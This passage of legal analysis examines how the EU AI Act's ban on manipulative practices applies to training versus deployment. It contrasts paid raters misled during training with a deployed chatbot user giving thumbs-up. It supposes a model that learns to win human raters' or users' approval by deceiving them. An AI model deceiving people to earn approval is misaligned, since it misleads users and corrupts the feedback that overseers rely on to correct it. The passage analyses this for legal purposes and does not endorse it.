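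The ban gives almost no protection to a rater whom a model misleads during training. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for testing in the real world. The Act therefore normally does not cover training. Even if it did, a rater who accepts a wrong answer may lose a little pay, which is hardly significant harm.

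The legal position changes once the product is in use, even if the company keeps training it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on ChatGPT does much the same job as a paid rater, but she is also using a system on the market. If the assistant has learned to win her approval by deceiving her, and this significantly harms her, the ban can apply to the company that supplies it.
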